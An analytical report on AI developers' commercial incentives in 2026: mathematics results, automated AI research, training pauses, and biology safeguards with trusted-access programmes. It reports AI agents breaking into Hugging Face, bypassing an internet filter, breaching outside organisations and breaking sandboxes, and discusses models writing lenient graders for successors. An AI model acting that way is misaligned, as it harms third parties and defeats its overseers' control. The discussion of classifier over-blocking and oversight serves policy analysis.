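Developers have little need to sell mathematical results if training on mathematics makes their models better at paid work. The best public evidence of this from a developer is a statement by Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, that the reinforcement learning system behind the Olympiad result also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. This shows that one training method works in several fields, but not that training on mathematics improved the programming, since the model could have learned from code directly, using tests as automatic rewards.

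Academic experiments test more directly whether training on mathematics helps models in other subjects. *General-Reasoner* (Xueguang Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained on questions from many subjects scored higher on a broad exam than models trained mainly on mathematics. The mathematics training still helped, but it was a poor substitute for practice in the subject itself. These models were far smaller than those of 2026, and larger ones may generalise better.

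Formal mathematics also overlaps with programming, because a Lean proof is a program. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, the model it sells to programmers, to write the Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. A model that can keep millions of lines of Lean consistent has probably learned something useful for large software projects.

The case for transfer to biology is much weaker. In June, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind still failed most of the company's own genomics test, when OpenAI's models were already settling open problems in geometry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, coding and parts of AI research will benefit a lot, and the slow work of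 choosing drug targets much less. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one without mathematics, and comparing them on code and biology, but none has published such a comparison.

### Scores, recruits and headlines

Mathematics also gives outsiders a simple way to compare models. Mint reports that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on school arithmetic problems, against 60% for children aged nine to twelve. FrontierMath later became a standard benchmark. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that this funding became public only after one of its models set a record there. Now that models have little room left to improve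 on the old tests, solving open problems is the obvious next way to show progress.

The effect on recruitment is harder to document. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude that an outside mathematician could not have used. Such access gives researchers who want the strongest tools a reason to join a developer, but no company has published figures on how many join for this reason.

OpenAI acknowledges the publicity motive, saying its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes proof was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. He deleted the post because GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the website listing the problems had missed. Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI’s Latest ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) argued that claims like this inflate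 technology valuations. The column also called language models "glorified pattern-matching tools", which is hard to defend after the results of 2026, but its criticism of careless announcements still holds.

The dates of Anthropic's share sale coincide with mathematics announcements, but this is weak evidence for the critics because such announcements were frequent. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, the day both companies announced their Exponential Time Hypothesis results, and the offering closed on 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Between 1 August and 24 November, however, 56% of days fell within a week of one of the releases described here, so a funding event on a random date would more likely than not have looked suspicious.

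The Riemann proof also came too late to raise the price of the new shares, which Anthropic had set before trading began, though it could still have raised the market price afterwards. Mint, citing AP, reports that Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce it so close to the stock market debut. That suggests both men knew the timing was sensitive. His question fits equally well with holding the news back until the sale was done and with wanting it out the same week.

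Rivalry better explains the timing in several cases. OpenAI says it began its work on the Millennium Prize Problems on 1 September because it had heard rumours that others had solved two of them. OpenAI and Anthropic later twice announced matching results on the same day.

### What mathematicians object to

Those rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked for almost a year on related fluid problems and put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex during that time. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, and he says he got no answer about training, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that de-identified data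 from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. It also noted that the proofs differ and acknowledged that the pair had reached a related result, about fluids without viscosity, first.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of this. Axios describes the problem as whether researchers can trust a developer's tools with unpublished work. The Copenhagen group made a similar complaint about Anthropic's enzyme system. The problem matters commercially because drug companies have the same worry and much more money than mathematicians.

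A second complaint is about the work left to others. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI himself, saying of the 166-page proof that "the paper is not written for humans". Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between the companies and mathematicians. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that after the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and called the release of more than 700 files at once a show of power.

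Machine checking solves only part of this problem. Mathematicians can now trust a result without understanding it, but they still want to understand it so they can use the ideas on the next problem. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences to explain the major results, and it has promised better citations. In August, experts had accused it of research misconduct over the citations in its ten results (Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). OpenAI's position on authorship is easier to defend. It argues that putting a human name on a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent both the person and the system.

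Mathematicians also suspect that companies show only their best results. OpenAI had its agents attempt all six open Millennium problems, and they solved one. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up after the September dispute asked AI companies to publish promptly, disclose prompts and computing costs, and avoid marketing exercises (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI partly complied in October, giving the number of problems attempted and the average computing used per result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company withheld the prompts and the computing used for each problem. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advises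 treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI says it is working towards a release but has given no date.

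## Research on AI itself, where the developer keeps the discovery

AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems, is the strongest commercial reason to develop AI that can make discoveries. A mathematical proof has few buyers, but a company that finds a cheaper way to train AI models can use it immediately, without a clinical trial, a regulator's approval or an argument with a customer over who deserves the credit. It can also keep the method secret.

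### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

The best public example is Google's AlphaEvolve, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. The system puts earlier versions of the program from a database into a prompt, and two Gemini models write new versions. Flash, the faster model, tries many ideas, while Pro, the stronger one, offers fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new program and adds it to the database. An evolutionary rule decides which programs go into later prompts, so new versions build on successful ones.

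One task was to speed up a piece of Gemini's code that multiplies large matrices. The code must cut the matrices into smaller blocks, and the best way to cut them is hard to guess. Suppose the original takes 100 milliseconds. Of three new versions, one takes 104 milliseconds, one takes 97 and one crashes. The 97-millisecond version goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until some version takes 81.

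That would be a speed-up of about 23%, which is what Google reported for the real code. Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The two figures imply that this code took up only about 5% of training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that.

Google reported other gains too. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity and had been in use for over a year. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip, and engineers checked that the circuit still worked correctly. It also made one widely used piece of AI code run up to 32.5% faster on graphics chips.

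The same announcement included a mathematical result that may be better known. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Google did not credit any of Gemini's training speedup to this result. The speedup came from a better way of dividing up the matrices.

All these figures come from Google, which did not report how many attempts failed in the engineering work. The job-scheduling figure is the most credible because Google measured it in daily use rather than in a test.

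### What one per cent is worth

Google has not said how much these savings are worth, but Anthropic's accounts give a sense of scale. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The table shows what a 1% saving would be worth to a company with commitments of that size. The 71% figure comes from Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and the 10% figure is an assumption.

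| What becomes 1% cheaper | Share of the bill | Value in one year |
|---|---|---|
| All computing | 100% | $707 million |
| Training, research and internal use | 71% | about $500 million |
| Only the final training of new models | 10% | about $71 million |

The last row is closest to Google's result, which concerned training time. Even that saving equals a 5% royalty on a medicine with sales of $1.4 billion a year, and it would arrive within months, while the royalty would take a decade or more.

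Anthropic has already committed to the payments, so a more efficient program would free up computing capacity rather than lower its bill. That capacity is valuable if the company is short of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than multi-year contracts, according to Rijo.

The value of an improvement depends as much on how much the user spends as on the percentage gain. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's second year, the logistics company FM Logistic used the system to improve its routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. That is worth about $30,000 at an assumed $2 a kilometre. A percentage gain a tenth as large is worth thousands of times more to a company that trains frontier models.

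Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design its chips. Google says the system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that used to take months of intensive human work. AlphaEvolve also made a 20% cut in the extra data that Spanner, Google's database system, writes to storage.

Google Cloud offered the same tool to selected customers in December 2025 and to everyone in July 2026. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger used it to make its machine-learned chemistry simulations about four times faster. Google earns cloud revenue from these projects, while the customers benefit from the faster programs.

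A developer keeps the whole gain from an improvement only while competitors lack it. If every developer trains its models 1% more cheaply, competition will probably force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. Developers therefore have a strong reason to find improvements before their rivals do, and automating the search is an obvious way to do that.

### How the developers measure progress

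AlphaEvolve also improves the models it runs on, though slowly so far. At 1% per cut, halving Gemini's training time would take about 69 cuts. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a much broader goal, which is for AI systems to take over research as a whole.

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

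Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a serious weakness because they could share the blind spots of the system they were judging.

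OpenAI measures the length of a task and Anthropic measures the share of the work, but neither measure shows how much faster the models improve. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Doubling the speed would require half the work to take no time. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

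Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models grow more capable, requires stricter measures once there is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, this means roughly twice the pace expected without a large contribution from AI. In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Its own estimates therefore did not yet show a sustained doubling, even though Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

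*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an outside study, suggests why. It gave two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An OpenAI model did similarly on one of the questions. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, the papers' authors may have favoured their own approach, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed at work that no automatic score could guide, unlike the problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded.

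Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a broader objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*. He accepts that AI is a useful coding tool but argues that human-level general intelligence will need new ideas, which better code alone cannot supply. He may be right, but a developer profits from faster coding whether or not it ever leads to general intelligence. The objection matters more for forecasts such as that of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

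### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without this loop.

The filing partly supports this. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic refers to "our increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development" and warns that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work. So the company already relies on AI to build AI and expects to do so more. But the passage is a risk disclosure, which companies write largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. It does not show how much of the expected profit depends on using AI to speed up AI research.

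Anthropic's earlier essay, *When AI builds itself* (June), was more cautious about timing. It gives the date "20XX?" for "closing the loop", the stage at which agents build and train their own successors. The threshold in the November amendment is much lower, since research could go twice as fast with people still in charge.

Anthropic's spending fits Mowshowitz's reading better than the risk factors do, because most of its computing goes to developing models. But that spending would also make sense if people did all the research, so "core" remains Mowshowitz's judgement. His argument about competition is stronger, because a developer whose research ran at half its rivals' speed would soon be selling an inferior model.

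Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

### Why the same capability worries people

Anthropic warned investors that models that help build other models could pass their flaws on to later ones, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate". For example, a model might write a program that grades its successor's training exercises but accepts answers that merely look right. The successor would learn to produce such answers, and might then write a grader with the same fault.

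New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. If they came twice as often, evaluators would have half as long for each one, though AI might speed up their work as well. AI can help with safety research, and Google DeepMind lists safety measures for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses, without giving details. But AlphaEvolve works only when a computer can score the result. A program's speed is much easier to score than a model's honesty, so automation will probably help capabilities first unless developers invest in better safety tests.

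In December 2025, OpenAI also called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Companies that profit by keeping their methods secret have a financial reason not to share that information.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work and made promises about slowing more.

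| Date | Step | Did it depend on rivals? | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Yes, under the new rule | Nothing |
| June | Anthropic offers to pause if other leading developers verifiably do so | Yes | Nothing so far |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its largest planned run | No | Weeks of training |
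| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training exercises | No | Several weeks of that training |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress and accepts outside evaluators inside Anthropic | The slowdown did, the evaluators did not | Some privacy |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves a release | No | Training time and a product |

Anthropic originally pledged to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it replaced that pledge with a policy that requires a pause only if Anthropic is leading the field and sees a material risk of catastrophe, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors carried on (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic denied giving in to market pressure and promised to match its rivals' openness and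 safety efforts.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the rivals who take over are less careful. But as Memorandum points out, participants in every arms race have used it. The argument also removes the obligation when Anthropic is behind, which is when commercial pressure is strongest. Anthropic gave the changed political and competitive landscape as its reason and did not claim that the danger had shrunk, so competition explains the change better than any new safety finding.

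On 4 June Anthropic published its essay on AI that builds itself and said the world should keep the option to slow or pause development. It had confidentially filed for its share sale three days earlier, the Miami Herald noted. Anthropic offered to pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The State of Brand, a commentary site, called this the easiest kind of safety pledge to make, because the verification systems do not exist and, by Anthropic's account, could take well over a decade to build.

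Some critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit their company. According to To Vima, he fears this could lead to a ban on open-source models, which compete with Claude on price.

Developers have both commercial and safety reasons to pause only if their rivals do too. Anthropic's computing bill is about $2.7 billion every two weeks, whether or not it trains anything. If it paused alone, it could use the chips to serve customers for a while, but those customers would leave once a rival released a better model. If every developer paused, none would lose customers to a stronger model, and all could sell the spare capacity. A joint pause would therefore cost a developer far less than pausing alone, and would do more to reduce the danger.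 An offer to join one is weak evidence of which reason a company cares about.

OpenAI's pauses are more informative because it acted without waiting for anyone else. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers six days later.

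On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, and any other work that let those models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

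Concern about safety explains these steps better than it explains the pledges, since OpenAI gave up training time and a product while its rivals kept working. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to take them. A model that exceeds its permissions is hard to sell to a bank, and another break-in could bring lawsuits. Delaying the largest training run is harder to explain as product quality control, because that model was not yet for sale.

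Sam Altman also cited safety when he said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that volatile markets had led other companies to delay their listings, and that OpenAI is expected to list by early 2027. A delay of a few months is therefore weak evidence that safety was the reason.

Anthropic also paused some work on its own. On 31 August, after its models had breached outside organisations during tests, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry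 and cooperating internationally. Anthropic accepted the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Saini and Wang describe as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI. Competition outweighed any wish to slow down alone. But the essay did not promise to stop releasing models, and the next release fits it better. On 9 November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it promoted for their lower cost and higher speed, according to Observer. A cheaper model need not extend what AI can do, but it lets Anthropic run more research agents for the same money.

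## Biological safeguards and access for paying scientists

In biology, developers worry more about people misusing a model than about AI agents escaping the systems meant to contain them, as happened before the training pauses of 2026. Much of what a drug researcher needs to know would also help someone make a biological weapon, so a filter that blocks weapon-makers also blocks paying customers.

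Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical research that overlaps with dangerous work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Squibb, which developed captopril in the 1970s, is now part of Bristol Myers Squibb, one of Anthropic's customers. The overlap is hard to avoid in toxicology, because every company must study how a drug candidate poisons animals before regulators let it test the drug in people.

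### Thresholds and filters

Developers base their safeguards on how much a model could increase a person's ability to do harm, which they call uplift. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, "Critical", includes helping experts create a dangerous new one. OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. It did so as a precaution, without firm proof that the model had reached that level.

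Anthropic's two thresholds are similar. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Under both companies' systems, a company whose model crosses the lower threshold must add safeguards but can still sell the model.

The main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic trains its classifier on examples built from written rules about what to allow. When the classifier blocks a biology request to Fable, the strongest Claude model on general sale, Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 5 has less knowledge of biology, so Anthropic believes it could give a malicious user less help.

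Even a good classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will then block about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. A looser classifier would block fewer scientists but miss more harmful requests.

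Anthropic has made its biology restrictions much broader in little more than a year. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the protections on Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain tasks. When it launched the much stronger Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

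The broad block was also convenient for business because programmers, who bring in far more revenue than biologists, could start paying for Fable 5 at once. Anthropic gave up little by blocking biologists, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would give up if drug companies were its largest customers.

### How much a model helps

It would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers test them on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with the help of AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks imitated a process that virologists use. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

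Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough calculation suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about nine percentage points in the internet group's favour to about six in the AI group's. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

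The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with them.

AI helped beginners much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues discussed in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. About nine in ten also reported little difficulty getting such information from the models despite their safeguards. The two studies are consistent if beginners in a laboratory fail mainly because they lack hands-on skill, which a model cannot supply.

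Developers now worry more about experts, who already have those skills. In its June system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Mythos is the same model as Fable but has looser filters, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted customers.

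Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September with specialist attackers, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next risk tier.

In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with teams working on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated how new its ideas were.

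In his blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would cross it. This is a serious gap, because a company that waits to see a score before deciding whether it is too high can always find a reason to wait for the next model. A numerical limit would be imperfect, since a team can beat a fixed test without being able to make anything, but Anthropic could at least say in advance what it would count as evidence.

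Evidence from actual use is scarce and disputed. In September Anthropic said it had found cases where its systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons. A Reuters report in Business Standard noted that the claim met some scepticism. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* went further than Anthropic's claim, saying that the company had stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential weapons. The difference matters because a scientist growing a pathogen for a vaccine can look much like one growing it for a weapon. If some of these people did mean harm, vetting cannot rely on a scientific job title.

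### What wrongly blocked research costs

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash after Fable 5's release, when AI researchers learned that biology and chemistry questions went to an older model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

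The companies' figures can understate how often safeguards interrupt biologists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all users, including programmers. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

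In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If both reductions applied to the same kind of request, 100 blocks at launch would have fallen to about nine.

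Working biologists have gained much less. In September Anthropic said the 85% cut applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medical questions. A patient can now ask Fable about a blood test, but the classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says this means the model is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

Anthropic's own benchmark results give a rough idea of how much quality a scientist loses to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of computer-based scientific work in several fields, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point loss is small partly because the weaker model still answers the blocked requests, and partly because most of the tasks probably trigger no safeguard.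 A toxicologist whose requests all trigger one would lose more.

On a test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, and the older Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. The test involves designing proteins that bind to drug targets and doesn't measure danger, but the scores show a problem with relying on a weaker model as the fallback, because Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and beat it. Anthropic still sends blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5, and it will have to keep choosing between a fallback that is old enough to be safe and one that scientists want to use.

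None of these figures measures how much legitimate research the safeguards stop. A developer could find out by asking working biologists to submit their ordinary requests for a month, having specialists judge which were harmless, and counting how many of those were blocked and how many days of work were lost. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a study. The results would show both companies how much a looser filter is worth to their customers, and would let outsiders judge whether the lost research justifies the risk of loosening the filter.

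### Two systems of trusted access

Both companies respond to the complaints with trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, around this system. It limited the April launch to qualified companies in the United States (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind*) and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide about seven weeks later (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

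Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the programme had enrolled its first participants by late August, when biologists outside it were still limited to Opus models. At first only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November Anthropic was inviting applications for Mythos 5.2 through what it called a recently expanded programme.

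| | GPT-Rosalind | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations with OpenAI business contracts, and US university laboratories through a separate plan | Life sciences professionals, through vetted organisations |
| What users get | Discovery tier: GPT-Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research. Research tier: looser access for frontier work, with GPT-6 Rosalind for a smaller group | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards suited to professional research |
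| Monitoring and records | Stricter monitoring in the Discovery tier; approval does not by itself bring zero data retention | Mythos prompts and answers kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring |
| Price per million tokens read and written | $5 and $25, or $15 and $75 for GPT-6 Rosalind | $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 |

OpenAI has published more detailed conditions for access. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an applicant organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must also have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. Only people with an approved need may use the model, and the organisation must withdraw their access promptly when that need ends. The person who applies for the organisation must also pass a government identity check.

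Anthropic's announcements are less specific about who qualifies. The company promises safeguards designed for professional research and development, with protections in other fields left in place. Neither company lists exactly what a vetted laboratory may ask. A full list would help people who want to misuse the models, but without one, a vaccine group may not learn whether its project is allowed until it has applied.

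According to its help pages, OpenAI monitors the less powerful Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, seemingly because it has vetted Research organisations more closely. This is reasonable if the danger comes from strangers posing as scientists, but less reassuring if it comes from a real scientist at a respected institution, who would have the strongest biology model and lighter monitoring. OpenAI depends on the institution's own staff controls to catch such a person.

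Conditions like these suit large drug companies, which already employ people to write and enforce such procedures. A five-person start-up may have no misconduct office, and OpenAI's free academic plan covers only US universities. The organisations best able to pay therefore also find it easiest to qualify. OpenAI has partly corrected for this in biodefence by promising, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, sponsored access for trusted developers of defensive tools.

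### How sales strengthen and weaken the safeguards

Drug companies and safety staff often want the same things. US rules on electronic records already require drug companies to keep a time-stamped history of who created or changed the data they submit to regulators. A similar record of requests to an AI model would help investigators find who asked for something dangerous. Drug companies also dislike filters that switch models mid-project, because switching makes their results harder to repeat. That gives developers a commercial reason to build classifiers that identify harmful requests more precisely instead of blocking a whole subject.

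A serious incident would kill people and also reduce the developer's sales. US export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable for weeks in 2026, and the company apologised to customers for the disruption. It restored access for a group of US organisations only after the government approved. Anthropic therefore has good reason to avoid giving officials another cause to intervene.

Customers' wish for confidentiality conflicts with monitoring, which is easiest when the developer keeps the prompts. To address this, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring still runs, but the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff review anything suspicious.

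This should let more laboratories accept monitoring. But if the suspect works for the customer, colleagues decide whether the case looks serious, and they may want to protect the company. Anthropic began phasing the system in this autumn. Until the system is ready, Anthropic's published exception to the 30-day storage rule for Mythos 5.2 covers some cybersecurity customers and does not mention life sciences.

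Commercial pressure to loosen the safeguards is easier to document. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic told Axios that it had started conservatively and was working to improve. Competition adds to the pressure, since a drug researcher blocked by Fable can apply for GPT-Rosalind, and vice versa.

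Between June and November, Anthropic released two stronger generations of Mythos, blocked fewer biology requests and let more organisations apply for the looser version. It says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. That may be true, because a more precise classifier can allow more harmless requests without letting through more dangerous ones. But Anthropic designed the filters and benefits from loosening them, so its claim alone is not enough evidence that they are as robust.

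Pricing also affects each company's incentive to approve laboratories. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so Anthropic gains from approving one mainly by keeping or winning its business. OpenAI charges a premium for GPT-6 Rosalind, which gives it a more direct financial reason to approve applicants, but there are so few that the extra revenue is probably still small.

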